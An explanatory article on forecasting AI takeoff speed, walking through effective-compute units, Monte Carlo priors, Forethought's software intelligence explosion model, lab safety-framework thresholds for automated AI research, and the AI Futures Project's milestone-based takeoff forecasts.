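# Probability distributions over AI takeoff speed: how many years of progress could fit into one year

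## What it means to fit several years of AI progress into one

AI takeoff speed is how fast AI capability rises once AI systems do much or all of the research that improves AI. Human researchers have led that work so far, with growing help from AI. Some forecasters expect that if AI takes over, improvements that used to take years will arrive within months, while others expect a modest speed-up that soon runs into obstacles. Nothing like this has happened before, so careful forecasters assign probabilities to a range of speeds instead of predicting one. For example, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress will fit into a single year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten will.

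AI progress could speed up because AI could greatly increase the supply of research labour. Expert researchers are scarce and take decades to raise and train, whereas a company that owned an AI researcher could run as many copies as its chips allowed. Forethought uses the name ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", for AI that could do all of this research without people, and defines it as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies thinking 30 times as fast. That would multiply the thinking that goes into AI research by 900. Some of that thinking would make software more efficient, so the same chips could run more or better AI researchers, which would then find further improvements. If progress accelerates in this way without extra hardware, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

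Multiplying research labour by nine hundred does not necessarily make progress nine hundred times faster. Researchers need chips for their experiments, and adding researchers does not increase the supply of chips. People working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Discoveries also get harder once the easy ones have been made, and at some point software presumably cannot get any more efficient. Forecasters who agree on the basic loop can still make very different predictions because they disagree about how much these factors slow progress.

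### The year of progress as a unit

Saying that AI is improving three times as fast as before requires a measure of progress. Forecasters mostly use effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines it more carefully for comparing two models. It is how many times more computing power the older model's developers would have needed to match the newer model with their existing algorithms, given about three months to adapt to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, METR counts a fourfold rise.

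Forethought defines a year of AI progress as a tenfold increase in effective compute, which is about the average annual increase from 2020 to 2024. Each additional year multiplies effective compute by ten again, so three years of progress is a thousandfold increase, six years a millionfold increase, and ten years a ten-billionfold increase. Doubling the pace therefore squares the annual growth factor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring something like 81-fold growth.

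These factors are hard to picture, so Forethought also compares them to the gaps between familiar models. Roughly three years separate GPT-2, which could write a fluent paragraph but soon became incoherent, from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Roughly three more separate GPT-3.5 from o3, which reasons at length before it answers and does well on hard mathematics and programming problems. "Three years in one" means an improvement of that size within a single year. It would also start from a much higher level, since by assumption the AI already matches top human experts at every part of AI research. For larger gains, Forethought cites a rough estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain, or six years of progress at the 2020–2024 pace, might give a company a thousand times as many AI workers, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable.

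Using this unit assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute brings the same gain in capability, which holds only if recent scaling trends continue. There is also no direct way to measure the difference in effective compute between two models with very different capabilities, because no single test suits both. Researchers used to compare how well models predict text, but that misses the gains from training a model to reason after its initial training. For its forecasting questions, METR instead used a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value.

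Forecasts also use different baselines. Forethought measures in years of 2020–2024 progress, while METR has used 2018–2024. A forecaster who uses a more recent, faster period as the baseline requires more progress for the same number of years. If today's pace were already double that of 2020–2024, fitting three years of 2020–2024 progress into one would require only 1.5 times today's pace.

Forethought's probabilities also concern software alone. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to growing compute and half to better software, which includes algorithms, data, fine-tuning and everything else except more hardware. It then holds compute fixed and asks whether software can deliver three years of *total* progress in one year. To do that, software would have to improve six times as fast as it did in 2020–2024. If compute kept growing at its old rate, it would add about half a year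 of progress.

### Stating uncertainty as a distribution

An invented example shows where such percentages come from. Suppose a forecaster believes that progress in the first year after full automation depends on two numbers. The first is the pace on the first day, which she puts between 1 and 8 times the 2020–2024 pace. The second is the ratio of the year's average pace to that first-day pace, which she puts between one half and two. Multiplying them gives the number of years of progress, at the 2020–2024 pace, that happen in that year.

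She also has to say how likely each value within her ranges is. The probability distribution that a forecaster assigns to an input before running the model is called a prior. When the uncertainty is about ratios, as it is here, forecasters often choose a log-uniform prior, which gives equal probability to ranges that span the same ratio. A first-day pace between 1 and 2 then has a one-in-three chance, the same as a pace between 2 and 4 or between 4 and 8. If she had spread the probability evenly from 1 to 8 instead, the range from 4 to 8 would have received 57% of it. The data don't determine which prior to use, so she has to rely on her own judgment.

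Monte Carlo simulation does the combining. A computer draws one value from each prior, multiplies them, writes down the answer and repeats this thousands of times. It might draw 5.2 and 1.6, which makes 8.3 years of progress, then 2.4 and 1.1, which makes 2.6, then 1.5 and 0.7, which makes about one. The share of runs that reach a threshold is the forecaster's probability of reaching it. (With only two inputs one can also do the sum exactly, as in the table below; models with more moving parts usually leave no such option.)

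A density curve is a smoothed histogram of the runs' results, and the area under it between two values is the chance that the result falls between them. Percentiles give the values below which fixed shares of the same results fall. Here, a tenth of the runs fall below 1.1 years, half below 2.8 and nine tenths below 7.5. An exceedance curve gives the chance that the result is at least as large as each threshold, so it starts near 100% and falls as the threshold rises.

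| Years of progress in the year, at least | Chance in the invented example |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 4% |

Subtracting one row's probability from another's gives the chance that the result falls between them. For instance, the chance of a result between three and five years is 24%. Forethought's two headline numbers are points on an exceedance curve, at three and ten years, and both are needed to work out the chance of a result in between. If 60% of runs reach three years and 20% reach ten, then 40% fall short of three and another 40% fall between three and ten, so the median is also between three and ten.

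The probabilities of reaching high thresholds are also the most sensitive to the priors, in relative terms. If the invented forecaster raises the top of her first range from 8 to 12 and changes nothing else, her chance of at least three years of progress in one year rises from 47% to 56%, while her chance of at least ten nearly triples, from 4% to 11%.

### Automation, calendar dates and slowdowns

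Much apparent disagreement about takeoff comes from comparing answers to different questions. Forethought's 60% is the chance of a fast year given full automation, meaning that ASARA exists and a developer has put it to work. It is not an estimate of when or whether that will happen. A forecast for a calendar date has to include the possibility that automation comes late or never. One example is the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, which METR asked about in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute.

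The law of total probability connects them:

P(fast year by the date) = P(automation in time) × P(fast year, given automation in time) + P(no automation in time) × P(fast year, given no automation in time)

Say a forecaster gives a 50% chance that automation happens in time, meaning early enough for a fast year to finish before the deadline. If it does, she gives a fast year a 60% chance. If it doesn't, she gives a 5% chance that a fast year happens some other way, such as through a surge in spending on chips. Her overall probability of a fast year by the deadline is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 33%. Her 60% and 33% are consistent because only the 60% assumes that automation happens in time.

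The rule also reveals disagreements that a single number hides. Ignoring the other routes to a fast year, one person might think automation is 90% likely to arrive in time, with a one-in-three chance of a fast year if it does. Another might put those probabilities at 40% and 75%. Both give a fast year a 30% chance, but if automation did arrive in time, the first person would raise their estimate only to one in three, while the second would raise theirs to 75%.

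Forethought also assumes that the developer never deliberately pauses to let people understand what the AI has found, to make the work safe or to assess legal risk. If the chance is 60% without such pauses, with a guess of 20% with them, and pauses are 30% likely, the overall chance given automation is 48%. A forecast of what will actually happen should allow for pauses in this way, but a government deciding whether to impose a pause needs to know the chance without one.

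### The window, the average and the peak

A forecast of compressed progress also needs to specify a length of time. Three years of progress in twelve months is three times the baseline pace on average, while the same progress in four months is nine times the baseline. Forethought finds a 57% chance of at least three years of progress within a year and a 41% chance within four months. For at least ten years of progress, the chances are 18% and 12%. Every simulated run that reaches a threshold within four months also reaches it within a year, so the 18% includes the 12%. In this model, about two-thirds of the runs that fit at least ten years of progress into one year do so within four months.

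The average pace of AI progress over a year can be much lower than the peak pace, so the two should be kept separate. If progress ran at twice the baseline for six months, ten times for the next three, and the baseline for the last three, the total would be 3.75 years of progress, an average of a bit under four times the baseline. A month at thirty times the baseline would add only two and a half years of progress. Forethought concludes that thirty years of progress will not fit into one year without a major change of paradigm. This claim is about the average over a year, so a few weeks at thirty times the baseline would be compatible with it. The peak may matter more to someone who has to test and approve new models, since it determines how much changes between one check and the next.

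### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI developers use this kind of measure to decide when their work calls for stronger precautions, and outside evaluators such as METR use it to check the developers. Anthropic's current policy, in effect since July 2026, has a threshold for automated research that the company can reach in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, meaning two baseline years' worth of progress in one year. The baseline comparison is with both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest pace it has seen without them over at least three model generations. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling,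 and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

In February 2026, Anthropic's phrase was "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", and in April it clarified that it meant aggregate capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. The February wording used a fixed calendar baseline, while the current wording relies partly on an estimate of how fast AI would have improved without AI's help. That is closer to what the company wants to know, but harder for anyone else to check.

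On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared in a share filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's grounds as "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than observations of current models. Five days earlier METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's central estimate as roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models.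 A doubling is about the smallest acceleration that would matter for takeoff, and even with inside access METR could not establish whether one had occurred.

Under Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model can reach Critical, the top risk level, on self-improvement in two ways. It can amount to a superhuman research scientist, or it can bring about a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a factor of two rather than five, but it applies over a different window. Nine months at the baseline pace plus three at five times that pace add up to exactly two years of progress in one, so the gap between the two thresholds depends on what "several months" means. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects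 that OpenAI defines neither that phrase nor a generational improvement. The wording may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new framework was in preparation, though on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still classified the company's newest model under the existing one.

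## The middle estimate: a 60% chance of three years in one, a 20% chance of ten

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson and Eth, concluded that AI improving AI software might outweigh diminishing returns, so that progress would accelerate even on a fixed stock of chips. It did not estimate how fast progress would get or how long the acceleration would last. Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated both in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published in August 2025. Their estimates fell between the views of most people writing on the subject at the time, who either doubted that such an acceleration would happen or expected it to be extremely fast and sustained.

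They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Its core is four lines long, so anyone with a spreadsheet can run it and see where the 60% and the 20% come from.

### The scenario

The simulation starts when an AI developer begins using ASARA internally, and it includes no pauses or added computing power after that.

The starting point, 30 copies of each researcher thinking at 30 times human speed, has a rough justification. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and runs its AI on chips that together perform 10^21 operations a second. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and the AI gets as much research out of each operation as a brain does, those chips can run the equivalent of a million people. That is a thousand for each researcher, which is about what 30 copies working at 30 times human speed would provide.

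The forecast depends on how much ASARA must multiply research labour by definition. If the threshold were ten, the forecast period would start earlier and progress would be slow at first, while at 100,000 much of the explosion would be over before the period began. Davidson and Houlden chose a level in between, partly because a long, slow start would make their assumption of constant compute more misleading. They regard that assumption as conservative because real companies would keep buying chips, which would add to progress.

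### How research turns into better software

The model tracks a single quantity, S, the level of AI software. S doubles when an improvement is as useful for research as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Some improvements make it possible to run twice as many copies, by halving the compute each copy needs. Others make each copy smarter or faster, and Davidson and Houlden convert those gains into an equivalent number of extra copies. Research labour is therefore proportional to S.

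Three equations describe how S grows:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

In the third line, d is a constant, like a, b and c. The d in dS/dt marks a derivative, so the left-hand side is the rate at which software improves. R is the total research input, which combines labour, L, with the computing power available for experiments, C. The exponent α is the weight of labour in that combination. The exponent λ is below 1 because parallel researchers duplicate effort, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Economists use such equations, called semi-endogenous growth models, for technology in general.

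Dividing the first equation by S gives the growth rate of software. Since C is constant and L rises in proportion to S, everything except S collapses into one constant:

growth rate = constant × S^(λα−β)

Software's doubling time is inversely proportional to its growth rate, so each doubling of S multiplies the doubling time by 2^(β−λα).

That exponent combines two opposing effects. With the paper's central values, λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a doubling of software doubles research labour, which by itself would speed up progress by 23%. It also uses up some of the easier discoveries, which by itself would slow progress by 16%. Together, these effects make progress about 3.5% faster, so the next doubling takes slightly less time than the last.

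Davidson and Houlden rewrite the rule with two quantities that are easier to estimate. One is the parallel-labour exponent, p = λα, which is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of parallel researchers doubles. The other is the returns to software research, r = λα/β, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Since β equals p/r, the exponent β − λα becomes p/r − p, and the rule is:

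next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

If r is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes equally long. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1, and a larger p makes the change bigger. At r = 1.2, for instance, each doubling is 1.7% shorter than the one before if p is 0.15, and 6.7% shorter if p is 0.6.

The same threshold appears in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. When compute is constant and research effort is proportional to the AI's efficiency, efficiency becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if r is above 1. This is possible because an endless series of shrinking doubling times can add up to a finite total, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never exceeds 2.

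The equations combine labour and experiments using a Cobb–Douglas function, which is a substantial assumption. It implies that each doubling of labour multiplies research input by the same factor, however scarce chips become relative to researchers. Someone who thinks extra researchers become nearly useless once they are queuing for chips would choose a different function and get less acceleration.

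### Four lines and a ceiling

Real software can't become infinitely good. No program will ever get the performance of a top expert out of a pocket calculator. Davidson and Houlden therefore add a ceiling, N doublings above the software that exists when ASARA arrives, and make r decline on the way there. The whole simulation repeats four steps:

1. Double the level of software.
2. Add the current doubling time to the clock.
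3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)).
4. Subtract r₀/N from r, where r₀ is the value r started with.

The program starts with r₀, N, p and the length of the first doubling. That length is the recent doubling time of software divided by the initial speed-up, which is how many times faster software progress becomes when the company deploys ASARA.

Because r falls by the same amount at every doubling, it reaches zero after exactly N doublings. At that point 1/r is infinite, so the next doubling would take forever and progress stops. Progress starts slowing much earlier, when r drops below 1, which happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the N doublings. A run that starts with r at 2 accelerates for half of the doublings, and a run that starts at 1.2 for only a sixth. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this straight-line decline is a very specific choice, which could be too generous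 or too harsh.

### The priors

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up, relative to software progress in 2020–2024 | 2 | 8 | 32 | log-uniform |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | log-uniform |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of overall progress at the 2020–2024 pace | 6 | 11 | 16 | uniform |
| Parallel-labour exponent, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | log-uniform |

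The speed-up range comes from surveys of AI researchers and simple economic estimates. The range for r comes from past gains in algorithmic efficiency, and the ceiling comes from comparisons with human learning and a lot of guesswork. Davidson and Houlden calculate p by multiplying λ = 0.6 by α = 0.5, and they know of no good evidence for the value of λ.

Each run draws p and r independently. One might object that both contain λα, so if that product is high, r should tend to be high too. The authors reply that their evidence bears directly on r, which is the ratio of how fast software has improved to how fast research effort has grown. If that ratio is known and p is higher than expected, β must be higher as well. They concede that a more sophisticated method is possible but doubt that it would change the results much compared with the uncertainty in the ranges.

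### From years of progress to doublings

The simulation counts doublings of software, while the forecast is in years of overall progress, so the results depend on how one is converted into the other. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. They start from an Epoch AI estimate that training efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level, doubles every eight or nine months. Including fine-tuning, prompting and other improvements made after the main training run shortens this to six months. They then halve the six months to three, because a doubling of training efficiency also makes it possible to train better models with the same compute, which they reckon is worth about two doublings in the number of copies.

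That gives four doublings for each year of software progress. Software supplied half of overall progress in 2020–2024, so if compute does not grow, each year of overall progress requires two years' worth of software progress, or eight doublings. Three years require 24 doublings, and ten years require 80.

It would be easy to arrive at a much smaller number. Three years of progress is a thousandfold rise in effective compute, and a thousand is about ten doublings. But those are doublings of effective compute, each worth about two doublings of software. (The remaining gap, between 20 and 24, is a matter of rounding. A tenfold annual rise is 3.3 doublings, and the authors use four.)

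The distance to the ceiling needs the same conversion. The rate must be eight software doublings a year, which puts the median ceiling 88 doublings away, although a footnote in the paper gives it as four doublings of effective compute a year. If each of those counted as only one software doubling, even the most distant ceiling, 16 years away, would be 64 doublings off, and no run could complete the 80 that ten years of progress require. But 18% of the published runs do reach ten years. A rough calculation also supports the eight-doubling rate. It holds the initial speed-up and p at their medians, varies r and the ceiling over their priors, and gives about an 18% chance of ten years in one.

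### A run at the median values

Suppose all four inputs take their median values, and ignore the ceiling to begin with. The first doubling takes 3/8 of a month, or 0.375 months, which is about eleven days. The exponent p(1/r − 1) is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), or −0.05, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.05), or 96.6%, as long as the one before. The first 24 doublings form a geometric series:

0.375 × (1 − 0.966^24) / (1 − 0.966) ≈ 6.2 months

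So three years of progress at the 2020–2024 pace would take about half a year. The infinite series adds up to 0.375 / (1 − 0.966), or about 11 months, after which software would be infinitely good.

Putting the ceiling 88 doublings away changes the later part of the run far more than the beginning.

| Years of overall progress (2020–2024 pace) | Software doublings | Months needed, no ceiling | Months needed, ceiling at 11 years |
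|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 16 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 24 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 32 | 7.4 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 40 | 8.3 | 15.1 |

Software doubles between 35 and 36 times in the first year, which amounts to 4.4 years of progress. Only about 0.4 years of that comes from acceleration during the run, because software starts out improving at eight times its 2020–2024 pace, and staying at that speed would have produced exactly four years of progress. The feedback loop raises the pace to a peak of about 10.7 times the 2020–2024 rate a little under five months in, when r drops below 1. Diminishing returns then outweigh the feedback, and progress slows. The second year brings about 1.4 years of progress and the third about half a year, which is what software used to contribute in an ordinary year.

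At the medians, the "explosion" is mostly a jump in the pace of progress on the first day, followed by a plateau and a decline. The run never gets near its ceiling of eleven years' worth of progress in any practical sense, since it would need more than a million years to complete ten. This shows that the ceiling in this model slows progress from the first doubling onward, though the million-year figure shouldn't be read as a prediction.

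The run also depends heavily on the Cobb–Douglas assumption. By the time it has made three years of progress, software has doubled 24 times, so research labour, counted in equivalent copies, has grown about 17-million-fold. The run assumes that each further doubling of labour helps as much as the first, even though the researchers still share the same chips for their experiments.

### Slower and faster runs

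Changing r alone can keep the median run from making three years of progress in its first year. If r starts at 0.7 and the other inputs stay the same, each doubling takes at least 9% longer than the last, and the first year brings 1.8 years of progress. With r still at 0.7, even the largest initial speed-up in the range, which makes software progress 32 times as fast on the first day, leaves the run needing a little over 13 months to make three years of progress.

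Such runs fade so quickly partly because compute is frozen. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* considers the case where r stays below 1 but companies keep adding chips at a steady exponential rate. More chips can run more and better AI researchers, so the research workforce grows faster than the human one used to. The feedback loop then amplifies the effect by a factor proportional to 1/(1 − r), which is twice as large at r = 0.75 as at r = 0.5. With Davidson's quick best guesses, software progress runs at 3.3 times its old pace and overall progress at 2.1 times. AI research speeds up without an explosion, and the faster pace lasts as long as the growth in chips does.

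In a run at the other extreme, r starts at 2 and the ceiling is 14 years away, while the initial speed-up and p stay at their medians. The first three years of progress take 3.6 months, and the next seven take another month. By the end of the first year, the total is about twelve years. The first day is the same as in the median run. The difference comes from r staying above 1 for 56 doublings instead of 15, by which time software is doubling about every seven hours.

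A doubling in seven hours is hard to interpret in practice, because new models have to be trained before they can do any research. The estimate of the initial speed-up allows for training time, and in one variant of the model, part of each improvement goes into shortening training runs. But the basic model sets no minimum time for software to double.

### The results

Davidson and Houlden count a run as reaching a threshold if any period of the right length contains enough progress, so the fast year doesn't have to begin on the day of deployment.

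| Overall progress (2020–2024 pace) | Software doublings | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 24 | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 80 | 18% | 12% |

They say that at most one significant figure should be taken seriously, so their summary gives 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. They do consider it meaningful to say that progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as in 2020–2024 and might be more than ten times as fast.

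The 57% is close to the result of a much cruder calculation. If every run kept its initial pace, it would make three years of progress in one whenever its initial speed-up was at least 6, which has a 60% chance under the prior. Acceleration lifts some runs that start slowly above the three-year threshold, while runs with low r fall below it. These two effects nearly cancel because r has a 58% chance of starting above 1. The 60% and 58% both follow from the ranges the authors chose. If they had centred the initial speed-up on 4 instead of 8, the crude calculation would have given well under 60%.

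Reaching the same three years of progress within four months depends much more on the feedback loop. At a constant pace, it would require an initial speed-up of at least 18, which has only a 21% chance under the prior. Yet it happens in 41% of runs, so at least half of those runs must have started slower and then accelerated.

Fitting ten years of progress into one is less likely than fitting three because the ceiling has to be more than ten years away, which rules out 40% of runs, and r has to start high enough to stay above 1 for most of the way there. With the other two inputs at their medians, r must start at about 1.6 if the ceiling is 14 years away and at about 2.2 if it is 11 years away. A fast start can't replace a high r, because at a constant pace it would take an initial speed-up of 20 to fit 80 doublings into twelve months. Davidson and Houlden think it plausible but unlikely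 that the ceiling will be far enough away and that r will also stay above 1 for long enough.

Their claim that thirty years of progress won't fit into one without a change of paradigm rests entirely on their judgment about how much better software can get. None of the priors allows a ceiling above 16 years, so no run of the simulation could have produced thirty, whatever the other inputs were.

More generally, they expect the model to understate the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions, because it extrapolates smooth trends. Superhuman AI might discover a new kind of progress that past data don't reflect, or the current approach to AI might stop yielding improvements soon after ASARA arrives. The simulated runs include neither possibility. Accounting for both would widen the published distribution, putting more probability on years with little progress and on years with more progress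 than any in the simulation.

### Where AI 2027 falls in the distribution

Davidson and Houlden also show where a well-known faster forecast falls in their distribution. AI 2027 is a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its research supplement, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, gives a median of eight months to get from a "superhuman coder" to a superintelligent AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden treat the superhuman coder as roughly equivalent to ASARA. The superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human expert by twice as much as that expert exceeds a typical one at a leading AI company.

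To compare this with their own results, they use rankings to estimate how many years of progress lie between the milestones. If the typical expert at such a company ranks about 1,000th in the world, climbing from typical to best is a thousandfold improvement in rank. Twice that gap, on a logarithmic scale, is a millionfold improvement. ASARA starts from the level of an average employee rather than the best one, which they count as another factor of 100, for a total of 100 million. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that an improvement of this size takes about a millionfold increase in effective compute, or six years of progress at the 2020–2024 pace.

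On this reading, AI 2027's median is six years of progress in eight months. The scenario then allows five more months for AI to become superintelligent in every domain rather than only in AI research. If that takes another four years' worth of progress, the total is ten years in thirteen months, which is about where the fastest fifth of Forethought's runs begins. This comparison is tentative and depends on several rough conversions. But it implies that a scenario many readers considered extreme has about a one-in-five chance of being too slow, according to a model whose authors consider themselves moderates.

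## The fast estimate: months from automated research to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project forecasts takeoff speed in calendar time. Its forecasters choose two levels of AI ability, such as an AI that can do all of a company's coding and an AI far better than people at everything, and assign probabilities to how long it will take to get from the first to the second. In AI 2027, their median was about a year. They later lengthened that estimate, but in November 2026 they became much more confident that a takeoff would start in 2027.

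A gap in months is easier to picture than a thousandfold increase in effective compute, and it needs no baseline period. But it is harder to interpret, because a short gap can mean either that AI is improving quickly or that the two milestones are close together.

### Earlier tests: the economy and automated tasks

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed an early version of this approach, based on economic growth, in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that takeoff would probably be slow, meaning that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now takes more than twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff would involve growth of about 19% a year. The test shows whether the world would get a few years of extraordinary but manageable growth as a warning. However, its result would come very late,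 and would depend on how fast businesses adopt AI as well as how fast AI improves.

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, Tom Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. Effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2020 to 2024, and at that rate the increase would take four years. Davidson's simulation, which also includes rising investment and AI's own contribution to research, gives a median of three years.

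### Four milestones and a research multiplier

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts much later, when AI already does all the coding. The forecast assumes that this happens in March 2027, as in the AI 2027 scenario, and that training compute does not grow afterwards. It then goes through four milestones.

| Milestone | Meaning | Research multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone: median (80% interval) |
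|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, with 30 copies for every human researcher | 5 | 15% chance of no time at all; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) |
| Superhuman researcher | Does the same for all AI research | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent researcher | Exceeds the best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the company's median researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
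| Superintelligence | Exceeds the best human professional by a similar margin at every cognitive task | 2,000 | |

"Twice as much" is measured on a logarithmic scale, so if the best researcher is four times as productive as the median one, a superintelligent researcher is sixteen times as productive as the best.

The last column comes from a thought experiment in which the company has a superhuman coder but cannot use it for research, and must continue with the same human staff and chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that no work would remain before the next milestone, because an AI that can do all the coding might already have the judgment that research requires. They give a 25% chance that the AI would lack only suitable training environments, which engineers could build in about two years. In the other 60% of cases, the missing skills would take much more compute or a scientific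 advance, and people would need about five years.

For the next gap, they assume diminishing returns, with AI researchers improving by the same factor each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. They estimate that AI will match the company's median researcher after about ten years' worth of research at the 2025 pace, and its best researcher after another five. Going from median to best therefore takes a 1.5-fold increase in total research. The gap to a superintelligent researcher is twice as large, so total research has to grow by that factor twice more. Since 15 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 34, people would need another 19 years.

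The very wide interval around those 19 years comes from the same calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the five years could be anything from 1 to 25. With one year, the formula gives 11 × 1.1 × 1.1 − 11, or 2.3 years. With 25, it gives 35 × 3.5 × 3.5 − 35, or a little under 400 years, close to the published upper figure of 380. A 25-fold range in the guess therefore becomes a range of about 165-fold in the result. They estimate the time from a superintelligent researcher to superintelligence by comparing it with this gap, and the interval for that estimate extends to a million years.

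The research multiplier is the rate at which software improves with AI's help, divided by the rate without it. A superhuman coder writes code perhaps a hundred times as fast as people do, but experiments still take time to run and somebody has to decide which to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland think most of the benefit would come from using chips better. The company could concentrate them on its most urgent project, run smaller experiments and catch bugs before they ruin a run. Multiplying their guesses for each effect gives 5.8, and they settle on a multiplier of 5.

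They tried three methods of estimating how many times faster the superhuman researcher would make progress. Multiplying guesses for separate effects, as before, gave 417, which they thought was too high. The second method, based on a survey, gave 26. It starts with staff who think 30 times as fast, and so have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought, which would make progress about seven times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers triples that pace, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by 2.5, but the loss of diversity among near-identical copies cuts the total roughly in half. The third method adjusts a survey of five current and former employees of AI companies, and gives 24. They chose 25. The two survey-based methods agree closely, but both use the same guess of 2.5 for the value of making every researcher as good as the best.

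The simulation combines the human-only times with the multipliers. As AI moves from one milestone to the next, the multiplier rises from m₁ to m₂. If it grows by the same percentage with every human-only year of work completed, the time that passes on the calendar is:

calendar time = human-only time × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

If the first gap requires 19 years of human-only work and the multiplier rises from 25 to 250, the estimate is 0.3 years. If the second requires 95 years and the multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000, the estimate is 0.16 years, or about two months. Both match the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland report. The second gap requires five times as much human work as the first, but the average multiplier is about nine times as high, so it takes roughly half as long. For takeoff to be this fast, automated researchers have to improve more quickly than the remaining problems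 get harder.

The median run reaches superintelligence in April 2028, thirteen months after the superhuman coder. (The AI 2027 scenario reaches it in December 2027.) The 80% interval runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, so the forecast gives about a 10% chance that takeoff lasts three months or less and about a 10% chance that it lasts more than seventy years. The long tail comes partly from holding compute fixed, because if software is very hard to improve, nothing else in the model can drive progress.

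Kokotajlo and Lifland also report estimates from a few forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company. The forecasters' median time from superhuman researcher to superintelligent researcher was a year, more than three times as long as the simulation's. But their interval ended at about two years, while the simulation's 80% interval extends to 56 years. So they expected a slower takeoff in the typical case but were much more confident that it would not stall.

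Subtracting one median date from another can give the wrong gap. The median dates for the superintelligent researcher and superintelligence are November 2027 and April 2028, five months apart, but the median gap is two months. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are three equally likely futures. The superintelligent researcher arrives in June 2027, November 2027 or March 2030, and superintelligence follows after twelve months, two months and two months respectively. The median dates are then November 2027 and June 2028, seven months apart, although the gap is two months in two of the three futures.

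### Research taste

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model starts from the present day instead of assuming a date for automated coding, and it allows computing power to keep growing. The model has three stages.

The first stage ends with the "automated coder", which the group defines as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder of AI 2027. For this stage, the model extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and adjusts the trend for changes in computing power and for AI's growing help with research.

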